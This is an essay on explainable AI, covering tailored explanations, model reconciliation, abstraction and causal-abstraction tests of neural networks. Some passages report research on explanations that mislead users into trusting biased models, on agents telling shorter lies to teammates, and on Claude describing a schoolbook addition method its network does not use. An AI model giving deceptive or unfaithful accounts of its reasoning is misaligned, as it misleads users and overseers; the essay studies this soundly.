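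Irrelevant facts can mislead listeners. In another experiment, people predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when people learned that the details had been picked at random, so they had probably assumed that anything they were told was relevant.

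### What a fact is worth to a listener

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, turned the choice into a calculation. They call the explanation $e$, the model's prediction $\hat y$ and the user's existing understanding of the case $u$. From a set of permitted explanations, the system should choose the one that maximizes

$$I(e;\hat y\mid u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(\hat y,e\mid u)}{p(\hat y\mid u)\,p(e\mid u)}\right]$$

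This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the average amount by which hearing $e$ reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Take a much simpler heart model that predicts disease only if a patient's blood pressure is high and his ECG, the trace of his heart's electrical activity, is abnormal. Each of these is true of half of all patients, independently of the other. Someone who knows neither fact about a patient expects the model to predict disease with a probability of one quarter, and has an uncertainty of

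$$\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

Now he learns the blood pressure. Half the time it is normal, which rules out a prediction of disease and leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time it is high, and the prediction depends on the ECG, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so learning the blood pressure removes about 0.31 bits. The same calculation applies to the ECG.

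| What the listener knows | Value of hearing the blood pressure | Value of hearing the ECG result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Blood pressure is high | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Blood pressure is normal | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The formula averages over patients. For a cardiologist who always knows the blood pressure, it gives the ECG result a value of 0.5 bits, even though the result removes all remaining uncertainty for half of her patients and is useless for the rest.

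The set of permitted explanations matters because, without any restriction, the system could get the highest possible score by repeating the prediction, which removes all uncertainty but explains nothing. In their worked example, Jung and Nardelli let an explanation use only a few of the model's inputs. Even then, an input that the model ignores can score well if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Miller found that people want causes and are dissatisfied with statistical associations alone, so a designer would have to check separately that the model relies on the chosen inputs.

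In Jung and Nardelli's algorithm, the user supplies $u$. The cardiologist, for example, might give her own risk estimate for each patient in a sample. The algorithm then looks for the few measurements $x_i$ that best account for the part of the network's predictions that her estimates leave unexplained:

$$\hat y \approx \alpha u+\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\qquad \text{with at most } s \text{ of the } \beta_i \text{ nonzero}$$

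If she already takes cholesterol into account much as the network does, the explanation will probably omit it, but will include a measurement that she underrates. This method can identify what she needs to hear, but she might have to estimate the risk of dozens of patients first. Jung and Nardelli did not test it on people. In their only experiment, a model predicted the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels, and they assumed that a user would know the average brightness of those pixels. In a follow-up, *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020) suggest collecting feedback through surveys or bodily measurements and using it to train the model itself, balancing accuracy against how well a particular user can understand the predictions.

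Some mistakes about $u$ do more harm than others. Suppose the simple model has predicted disease, and the system wrongly assumes that the patient knows his blood pressure is high. It tells him only that his ECG is abnormal. Given what he knows, this raises the chance of the prediction from a quarter to a half, so the opposite prediction still seems just as likely. If the system wrongly assumes that he doesn't know about his blood pressure, he only loses a few seconds hearing a familiar fact. When in doubt, it is therefore usually better to assume that people know less, as long as the explanation stays short.

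### Correcting a false belief

Sometimes the listener's problem is a false belief. If the heart patient thinks a low peak heart rate is a sign of fitness, telling him that his peak was only 118 will make the estimate of 0.71 look even stranger.

In AI planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions, one method for such cases is called model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a system should look for the smallest set of true corrections to the user's beliefs that would lead the user to judge its plan the best one.

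Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. An onlooker who doesn't know about the danger will think tucking in the arm is a waste of time. To correct this, it is enough to tell the onlooker that Fetch can only move with its arm tucked in.

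To find such a correction, a program starts from the onlooker's beliefs and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. After each attempt, it works out the best plan under the corrected beliefs, and it stops when no plan is better than the robot's. In simulated block-stacking problems where the onlooker had ten false beliefs, correcting two or three was enough, but delivery problems with five false beliefs took four or five corrections. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds when there were three false beliefs, but up to almost two hours when there were ten.

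The shortest explanation may stop working when the listener learns more. The onlooker doesn't know that tucking in the arm also makes Fetch crouch. If she later hears that Fetch must crouch before moving, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation, that Fetch must crouch before moving and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch, will still be enough whatever else she learns about the robot.

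Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a follow-up paper. Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and had to judge whether its route was the best one. Their maps were out of date, but they could ask for corrections. Most of those who asked judged the route correctly. In a separate experiment, people wrote the corrections themselves. Twelve of them mostly marked every difference between the two maps, while ten whom the researchers had asked to be brief mostly found the smallest sufficient set of corrections.

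When a route was already the best one on their own map, the participants who judged routes still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The game encouraged caution by penalizing wrong answers, but people also find it hard to work out the best route. Model reconciliation assumes that the user reasons as well as the computer, so it doesn't help someone who has all the relevant facts but can't work out what follows from them.

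It also requires a complete description of what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the system has one, and in the 2018 study the researchers knew what was on the participants' maps because they had drawn them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, since nobody wants to tell a machine everything they believe. When a worker hands over an unfinished task, the system may also have to write its report before anyone knows who will take over, so *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) does not model the reader at all.

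An AI system that doesn't know what a user believes can choose an explanation that works for several sets of beliefs the user might have, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. It can also learn about the user along the way. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a program that argues with a person and, after each argument, updates the probability it assigns to each set of beliefs the person might hold.

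Users can also guide the explanation by asking questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people ask why the planner did not do something else, and it adds their suggestion to the problem as a constraint. The heart patient could similarly ask what the network would have predicted if his heart rate had reached 160. He would not have to describe his beliefs, and his question would be a strong hint about which of them to correct.

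### Letting the user rank the reasons

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, choose explanations by what the user prefers to hear. Their explanations are rules, such as "if peak heart rate is below 120 and there is chest pain during exercise, then high risk". A program first collects rules that match the network's predictions without exception in the training data. Often dozens of them apply to the same person. The user ranks a few of these, and the program looks for weights that reproduce the ranking when each rule $r$ gets the score

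$$\sum_{j\in r} w_j + w_{\text{supp}}\,\text{support}(r)+w_{\text{conf}}\,\text{confirmation}(r)-w_{\text{comp}}\,\text{length}(r)$$

The first term adds up the user's weights for the measurements the rule mentions. Support is the share of all cases that fit the rule. Confirmation measures how much more common the rule's conditions are among cases with the same prediction than among other cases. The program then uses the weights to rank all the rules, including those the user has not seen.

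In one example, a simulated user ranked ten rules that explained why a network had classified a breast tumour as benign. The program's top three included two unseen rules, both of which were in the user's true top three. But the program gave brevity a weight of zero, although brevity had the largest weight in the user's true preferences. Eight of the ten rules were equally long, so the ranking contained little information about brevity. The mistake did not matter for this tumour, but it could matter for another patient if the system reused the weights and the rules varied more in length.

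Greco and colleagues recommend that users rank 7 to 12 rules, which is less work than estimating the risk of dozens of patients. They have not yet tested the method on people, only on simulated users whose preferences had exactly the form that the formula assumes. Real people's preferences may not fit that form. For example, someone might like a rule about blood pressure only if it also mentions age, which a sum of separate weights cannot express.

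### Unwelcome facts

Explanations that favor what people like to hear may neglect what they need to know. Suppose the heart patient ranks rules about cholesterol high, because he can change his diet, and rules about chest pain low, because they frighten him. His explanation will then be mostly about cholesterol. Even if all of it is true, he could reasonably conclude that a better diet would solve most of the problem, when chest pain contributed +0.17 to his estimate and cholesterol only +0.05.

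Some researchers regard agreement with the user's preferences as a goal in itself. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, treats a factually correct explanation as a failure if it contradicts what the user likes. That makes sense for a film recommendation, which is meant to match the user's taste, but not for a diagnosis.

Some evidence supports selecting by preference. In two experiments, *Selective Explanations* (2023) showed people only the parts of a model's reasoning that fitted their own input or that of similar users. This reduced over-reliance on the AI, although some of the benefits came from the chance to give input at all. Short explanations can also increase over-reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when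 it came with a brief explanation.

A company could also leave out unwelcome facts on purpose. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in a study with domain experts that explanations can mislead people into trusting a biased model, even when the explanations closely match its outputs. Lying may also be tempting, since a lie is sometimes shorter than the truth. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people about a rescuer who takes a detour because of rubble in several places but tells a teammate that a single door is blocked. Many found this acceptable. Support fell if the teammate would later find out, except among people asked to imagine the teammate as a robot.

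A safer design would let preferences decide only part of the explanation. The system could always mention any measurement that shifts the estimate by 0.10 or more, and use the patient's ranking to choose among the rest. The heart patient would then hear about his chest pain and heart rate whether he wanted to or not, and about his cholesterol because he was interested in it.

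## How abstraction makes an explanation shorter

After a system has chosen which facts to mention, it has to decide how much detail to give about each one. The heart patient could hear that his heart rate peaked at 118 beats a minute, that his peak heart rate was low, or that his exercise test was abnormal. Each description fits more patients than the one before.

Abstraction turns the detailed description into the coarser ones. Mathematically, it is a function $f$ that maps every detailed state to a coarse one, so that several different states become the same. A function that replaces heart rates with "low", "normal" and "high" might map both 110 and 118 to "low", and someone who hears only "low" can't tell which it was. Another option is to drop some facts entirely. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true in a situation, and $\Lambda$ is the set of facts to leave out, then

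$$f_\Lambda(s)=s\setminus\Lambda$$

Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations. If the abstraction function drops seven of the facts, eight combinations remain, each standing for 128 of the original ones.

### More general terms

An ontology is a formal description of a subject that lists its concepts and the relations between them, such as angina being a kind of chest pain. A program can use these relations to replace specific terms with more general ones. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts heart attacks. The doctor's explanation mentions a type of chest pain, an upsloping segment on the heart trace and a risk of 89%. The lay version replaces the two findings with "high blood pressure" and the percentage with "high".

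The program can make this substitution because the small ontology in the example defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings. Cardiologists would reject that definition, since doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it. The example is only an illustration, but a real program would also apply whatever definition its ontology contained, even a wrong one. Building a good ontology for every dataset also takes a lot of time, and linking the data to an existing general-purpose ontology requires people to check and adjust the links.

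Applied to the heart patient, the method could produce these three levels:

| Level | Explanation | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Risk of 0.71: chest pain during exercise (+0.17), peak heart rate of 118 (+0.12), cholesterol of 290 (+0.05), normal blood sugar (−0.03) | How the other nine measurements counted |
| Findings | High risk, because of chest pain during exercise, a low peak heart rate and high cholesterol | The exact values, and how much each one counted |
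| Body functions | High risk, because your heart did not respond normally to exercise | What was abnormal about the response, and that cholesterol was high |

At the coarsest level, the ontology groups chest pain and heart rate under "response to exercise", with a combined weight of +0.29. It groups cholesterol and blood sugar under "blood tests", but their weights nearly cancel, adding up to +0.02, so the program omits that group. The patient therefore doesn't hear about his cholesterol, which he might be able to lower by changing his diet.

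The best level can also differ from term to term. A patient who coaches cyclists may want the exact heart rate but only a rough description of his heart trace. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) presents a method that allows for this. It gives each concept in a knowledge graph (a network of concepts joined by labelled links) a weight between 0 and 1 for how familiar or useful it is to a particular user.

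The paper's example is a rule that predicts a high income for people who have a PhD and work more than 65 hours a week. In the graph, "PhD" belongs to "higher education" and the long hours belong to "overtime". For each condition $c$ in a rule $r$, the program looks at the original term and the more general ones above it, a set written here as $A(c)$, and picks the one with the highest weight $w_u$ for user $u$. The average of these weights shows how well the rule suits the user:

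$$P_u(r)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{c\in r}\ \max_{v\in A(c)} w_u(v)$$

A general reader who gives "higher education" a weight of 0.9 and "overtime" a weight of 0.85 gets a rule in those terms, with a score of 0.875. An expert who gives "PhD" 0.7 and the exact hours 0.9 gets the rule in its original wording, with a score of 0.8. When the program combines short rules into longer ones, it multiplies this score by a measure of the rule's accuracy and keeps only the combinations whose result exceeds a threshold.

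On five datasets, including one about heart disease, the new explanations matched the users' weights better than the original ones did, but their predictions were slightly less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is expected because "higher education" also includes people with only a bachelor's degree, whom the original rule did not cover. The users were an imaginary expert and an imaginary layperson whose weights ChatGPT supplied, so the results show that the program follows the weights it receives, but not whether people find the explanations clearer.

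The graphs came from WordNet, a database of English words, in which "education" falls under "activity", then "event" and finally "entity". A program that always chose the most general term would therefore explain people's incomes using "entity", which is too general to be informative.

### Just enough detail to answer a question

Few patients would be willing to weight hundreds of concepts. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, infer a suitable level of detail from the user's question instead. In their example, a Mars rover drives back to its base to recharge before it collects a rock sample, and an operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*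 (2021), develops the method, which has four steps:

1. **Build simplified models.** The rover's full model contains everything its planning program takes into account. The designers list the facts that users may not know about. In this case there are five: three about the battery level, one about storage space and one about solar panels. Leaving out different combinations of these facts gives up to 32 models. They form a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and a link between any two models that differ by one fact.
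2. **Locate the user.** The operator's route fails in every model that includes the fact that the rover needs a battery level above 75% to sample rock. Someone who had this in mind would not have suggested the route, so the program rules out those models.
3. **Keep the coarsest models that remain.** Any added fact that rules out the route for a person who knows very little also rules it out for a person who knows more. The program therefore doesn't have to find out exactly which model the operator has.
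4. **Add the cheapest facts that answer the question.** The cost of a fact is the number of changes it makes to the user's model. If the user has suggested several alternatives, the program picks the fact with the lowest cost per alternative ruled out, and repeats this until none are left.

The operator learns that the rover needs a battery level above 75% to sample rock and has to recharge at the base first. The explanation leaves out storage and solar panels. An engineer who already knows about the battery might ask why the rover doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way, and would learn that they are not active. Neither the operator nor the engineer has to describe what they know.

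Finding the shortest explanation is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Choosing one fact at a time is a good shortcut. On simulated rover problems with four suggested alternatives each, it took an average of 49 seconds and produced explanations with an average of 11.4 changes. An exhaustive search took 204 seconds and reduced the average to 10.9. Explaining every missing fact would have required about 193 changes.

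Unlike model reconciliation, this method doesn't require a full description of the user's beliefs. But in its basic form it assumes those beliefs are incomplete, not wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues show that it can also handle false beliefs, although the explanations may get much longer because they cover every use of a relevant fact, including those the user already knows about.

The researchers also tested whether less detail helps people. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle game that involved pushing a box to a target. They knew which actions were available, but not what the actions did, or that they had to turn on a switch before pushing anything. Whenever they tried an impossible move, they received an explanation of why it had failed. Half of the students saw the complete rules and state of the game. The others saw only the parts that concerned a requirement they had just violated,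 plus the parts they had been shown after earlier failures.

Students who got the reduced explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, while the rest took 200.9 seconds. They rated their workload at 8.4 out of 20, compared with 10.1 for the rest, and most of this difference was in mental demand. This is modest evidence that less detail helps, because there were only 14 students in each group and no reported significance test. The study did not test the lattice search itself, because the game picked a violated requirement at random without trying to work out what the student knew.

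### Regions of adjustable size

The lattice method relies on facts and rules that engineers have written down for the planner, and a trained neural network contains no such list. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a program that describes how a network responds to whole regions of possible inputs and lets the user make the description more or less abstract.

For example, an engineer could ask when the heart network estimates a risk above 0.5. Fanoos would start with a "box", which is a range for each of the thirteen measurements, and calculate limits on the risk estimate within it. If the upper limit is 0.5 or less, Fanoos discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box into two or three along its longest side and checks each piece the same way, until the pieces are as small as the settings allow. A box covering peak heart rates from 71 to 202 might become two boxes, covering 71 to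 136 and 137 to 202. Fanoos never discards an input with an estimated risk above 0.5, because the limits hold for the entire box, but some of the boxes it keeps may also contain patients at lower risk.

Fanoos then searches a prepared list for descriptions that hold throughout a box, such as "low peak heart rate", and selects a small set that covers all the boxes. If no description fits, it prints the numerical ranges. The program uses smaller boxes when the user asks for a less abstract answer, so that it can find narrower descriptions, and larger boxes when the user asks for a more abstract one. It doesn't need an ontology that ranks terms by generality, because general terms are the ones that still hold over large boxes.

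Bayani and Mitsch tested this in more than 130 simulated conversations about two systems, a neural network that balances a jointed pole and a statistical model that predicts how busy a computer's processor is. For the processor model, a request for more abstraction typically removed 7 or 8 of the alternatives listed in the answer, and a request for less added 7. No people took part, and most readers would find the answers hard to follow. One begins with two decimal numbers, followed by five conditions on the angles and speeds of the pole and the cart. The method could also become slow for networks with many inputs, since halving each of the heart network's thirteen ranges once could produce 8,192 boxes.

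### Concepts instead of pixels

Descriptions of input ranges are of little use for images because the inputs are pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a person. Feature attribution has the same weakness, since for images it is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with captioned pictures, such as a photo of a cab with the word "cab" underneath. Researchers trained one network that relied on the photo and another that relied on the caption. Fifty people then used saliency maps to judge whether a network was relying on the photo or the caption. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

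*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that measures how a network responds to a concept the user chooses. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". They collect pictures of striped things and pictures of other things, and record the network's activations at one layer for each picture. They then train a simple classifier to find a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

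The next step is to take a picture of a zebra, with activations $a$, and work out how the network's zebra score $h(a)$ would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of $v$. This is the directional derivative:

$$S=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

Imagine a layer with only two activations. If the zebra score rises by 0.4 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second, and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S = 0.4\times0.6-0.1\times0.8=0.16$. The result is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The calculation is repeated for every zebra picture $x$ in the training set $X$, and the TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive result:

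$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely affects the prediction for any picture can still score 1. Even a meaningless direction may score high by chance, so researchers compare the result with scores for "concepts" made from random pictures. Yeh and colleagues also point out that researchers may find several concepts mildly related to a prediction and still miss the most important one.

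A cardiologist could apply the method to the heart network too. She could pick out some patients with poor exercise tolerance and some without, and test whether moving the activations towards "poor exercise tolerance" raises the risk estimate. This would combine chest pain, heart rate and perhaps other measurements into a single concept that she already uses, even though nobody had it in mind when training the network. The TCAV score would describe the network's high-risk patients in general, so to explain the estimate for one patient, she would need the value of $S$ for him.

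### Short explanations can be hard to follow

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested how far an explanation can be shortened before people stop liking it. They used a logic-based program that detects events such as illegal fishing and heavy fog, and records every step of its reasoning. The researchers could shorten these records by removing trivial steps (such as restating a fact the user had supplied), linking rules (which state why certain facts lead to a conclusion), or background knowledge (such as the locations of ports).

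The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw six pairs of explanations, a shorter and a longer one, and rated how understandable, detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy they were. People generally preferred the longer version. Linking rules were especially important for coherence. One participant called an explanation of a fog forecast "disjointed" because it listed weather conditions without saying why they would cause fog. Five people with a defence background also took part. One noted that, under the law, "illegal fishing activities" can take place without any fish, so the program's conclusion would have made little sense without the rule covering this.

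However, people did not want every detail. When they compared the full record with a version that left out only the trivial steps, 65% said the full record added nothing helpful, and many found it repetitive. Participants also thought an explanation of a heatwave warning didn't need to mention that 35 degrees is more than 25. Opinions on background knowledge were mixed. The study measured what people liked, so it can't show which explanations lead to better decisions.

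These results are consistent with those from the puzzle game, in which shorter explanations helped. Those explanations left out facts unrelated to the student's mistake but kept the requirement that explained it. Removing a linking rule takes out information that readers need, so they have to work out the connection themselves.

The heart patient might have the same difficulty with "Your heart rate stayed low, so your risk is high". Adding that a healthy heart speeds up during hard exercise makes the explanation longer but easier to follow.

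A short explanation, such as "flat ST segment", can still be difficult if its concepts are unfamiliar. The lattice method scores an explanation only by the number of changes it makes to the user's model, but Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity and mental effort also matter. They suggest that designers arrange the lattice so that the program tries easy concepts first. Their 2018 paper demonstrates explanations at different levels with a robot that puts away groceries and needs help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A layperson who asks why it can't finish the job alone learns that the shelf is out of reach. An expert who suggests a particular grip learns that holding the jar that low would make the robot hit the table.

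### Concepts without names

"Out of reach" works as an explanation because people already have the concept. The same is true of every term in an ontology, since people choose the terms. TCAV is slightly more flexible because it requires a set of examples rather than a word. But someone has to recognize the concept to collect the examples, and a concept that people recognize usually already has a name.

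If the heart network sorted patients by a combination of measurements that no cardiologist had singled out, the ontology would have no general term for it and nobody would think to test for it with TCAV. Both methods would therefore leave it out, as feature attribution would. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work. Fanoos can't name such a combination either, but it might print only numerical ranges, from which the engineer would at least learn that none of its available descriptions fits those patients.

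## When a simplified explanation is still true

Leaving out a detail doesn't make a statement false. Someone who hears that a heart patient's peak heart rate was "low", instead of 118, gets less information, but it is still correct.

Leaving out a restriction is riskier. It may be true that a low peak heart rate is a warning sign in patients who don't take beta-blockers. Without the phrase about beta-blockers, the sentence is simpler, but it covers more patients and is false for some of them.

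Merging categories can simplify a description while keeping it accurate, but it can also remove necessary information. Belle (2018), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Models*, imagines a university where a group of students is equally likely to get a 7, 8, 9 or 10 in an easy course. If "ok" replaces 7 and 8, and "good" replaces 9 and 10, each has a probability of 50%, and the simpler description is still accurate. But suppose 90% of computer science courses are hard and 80% of physics courses are easy. If the two subjects are merged into "science", nobody can say how likely a science course is to be hard without knowing how many courses each subject has.

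Explanations of a network's output often include a claim about how the network reached it, and that claim is harder to check. "Your risk is high because your heart did not respond normally to exercise" suggests that the network combined the chest pain and the heart rate into an assessment of the patient's response to exercise, then used that assessment to estimate the risk. If it never did so, the explanation may misdescribe the network even if it is accurate about the patient.

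### Swapping part of a calculation

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a complicated system is true. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to test explanations of neural networks. Each explanation is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The causal model explains the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

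Their example is a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. One might guess that it adds the first two and then the third, as a person might. The simple model therefore has a variable S for the sum of the first two numbers, and its output is S plus the third. The researchers also have to guess which group of activations holds S. They can then test both guesses together:

1. Run the simple model on (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
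2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). S is now 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set S to 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same change in the network. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the chosen activations, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. If the guesses are right, the network's output is 12.

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. A result of 12 is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the activations hold the sum of the first two numbers. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the sum of the last two numbers would also produce 12. Swapping in values from (4, 0, 9) tells these possibilities apart:

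| What the activations hold | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 7 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 10 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 13 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to try. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair, and another group of activations passes the same test for the third number, the simple model is a true description of the network, even though it leaves out nearly everything the network computes.

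Other methods provide weaker evidence. A probe might find the sum of the first two numbers in activations that have no effect on the output. Feature attribution can show that a group of activations matters, but its single score for the group doesn't reveal what the activations hold or how the network combines them with others.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the test on a version of BERT that judges how two sentences are related. For example, it has to recognize that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of such pairs right, and the swaps showed that it partly followed a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network, which got only 46% right, showed no sign of this procedure.

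### Explanations that are partly true

Perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, according to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Researchers therefore report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps that have the predicted result:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N_s(b)=C_s(b)\bigr]$$

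Here $D$ is a set of input pairs. $C_s(b)$ is the simple model's output for input $b$ after it receives a value from input $s$, and $N_s(b)$ is the network's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

A simple model can correctly predict all of a network's answers without quite describing how the network gets them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with only four possible inputs and a simple model with two variables to test. The test swaps internal values between inputs, with 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, or 32 swaps in total. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but six swaps give the wrong result, so its score is 26/32, or 81.25%.

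Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition experiment on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fitted better than hypotheses about other partial sums, but it failed for many of the swaps.

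Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network is in different states for different inputs. They therefore combined several simple models, using each for the inputs it fits best, and left some inputs unexplained. An explanation that covers more inputs tends to be less accurate.

Accuracy alone is easy to achieve. A simple model with no internal variables can't be wrong about the inside of the network, because it doesn't describe the inside at all. At the other extreme, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls this "not very useful".

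In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs for which an explanation holds. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". The hypothesis that a certain location held the final answer scored about 0.78. They then looked for a large group of inputs in which nearly every pair passed the swap test in both directions. In most of these inputs, "A and B" was false. When it is false, the answer depends only on C, so a location that tracks only C seems to hold the answer. They also trained a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

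A classifier like this could be more useful to the cardiologist than an overall score, because even if an explanation of the heart network held for 78% of patients, she would still need to know whether it held for the patient she was treating.

### Mappings that fit anything

The addition example assumes that the sum has its own group of activations. Trained networks usually spread information over many activations, each of which helps store several things. Researchers therefore apply a mapping to the activations, usually a rotation. This is like turning the grid on a map, which changes the coordinates of every town without moving any of them. The researchers then swap some of the new coordinates and rotate back. A program searches for the rotation with the highest IIA.

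Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between the algorithm and the network can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer's activations still identify the input and that some setting of them can produce any given output. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can work out what the input was, do the algorithm's calculation itself and choose activations that lead to the predicted output. A perfect score is then no evidence of how the network works.

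The researchers gave language models sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a powerful mapping, it scored 100% even on models that couldn't do the task because their parameters were still random. When the researchers followed one model through its training, simple rotation mappings came close to 100% only at the end.

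This suggests allowing only simple mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that nobody has yet found a variable in a large language model that requires a more complicated mapping, although small networks trained on special tasks do contain some. Sutter and colleagues think the restriction may be reasonable if evidence shows that the network stores the information in this simple way. Without such evidence, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

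Researchers can also test an explanation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used names that were not in the mapping's training data, the score was low. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general method.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network technically implements every algorithm that some mapping can fit to it, but they deny that this always explains much. They think a good explanation should help people predict what a system will do in new situations. Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. Suppose we explain her success by saying that she compares the two shapes, then the two faces, and then the results. If so, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, and if she fails, our explanation was too general.

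Testing on new cases seems the better safeguard because it doesn't rely on an assumption about how networks store information. It also fits the cardiologist's needs, since she will use the explanation for patients the researchers never saw.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model's description of its own method may be mathematically correct but not match what the model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the model correctly added 36 and 59, the researchers asked how it had done so. It described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

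The researchers traced the activations and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95.

The component for "6 plus 9" also became active in other texts that involve hidden addition, such as a journal citation in which the year follows from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

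Claude's description correctly explains why the answer is 95, and a child could use it to do other sums. But it includes a step, carrying the 1, that the researchers did not find in the network. A swap test could also check the school method. Adding 31 and 52 involves no carrying, so if the network used the school method, copying its "no carry" signal from that sum into 36 + 59 should change the answer to 85. If no part of the network has this effect when copied, the school method isn't a simplified version of what Claude does.

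Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add. Tracing the model's computation gives good evidence for the two paths but can't rule out others, because the method captures only a fraction of that computation, even for short questions. Some of what it shows may also be a product of the method.

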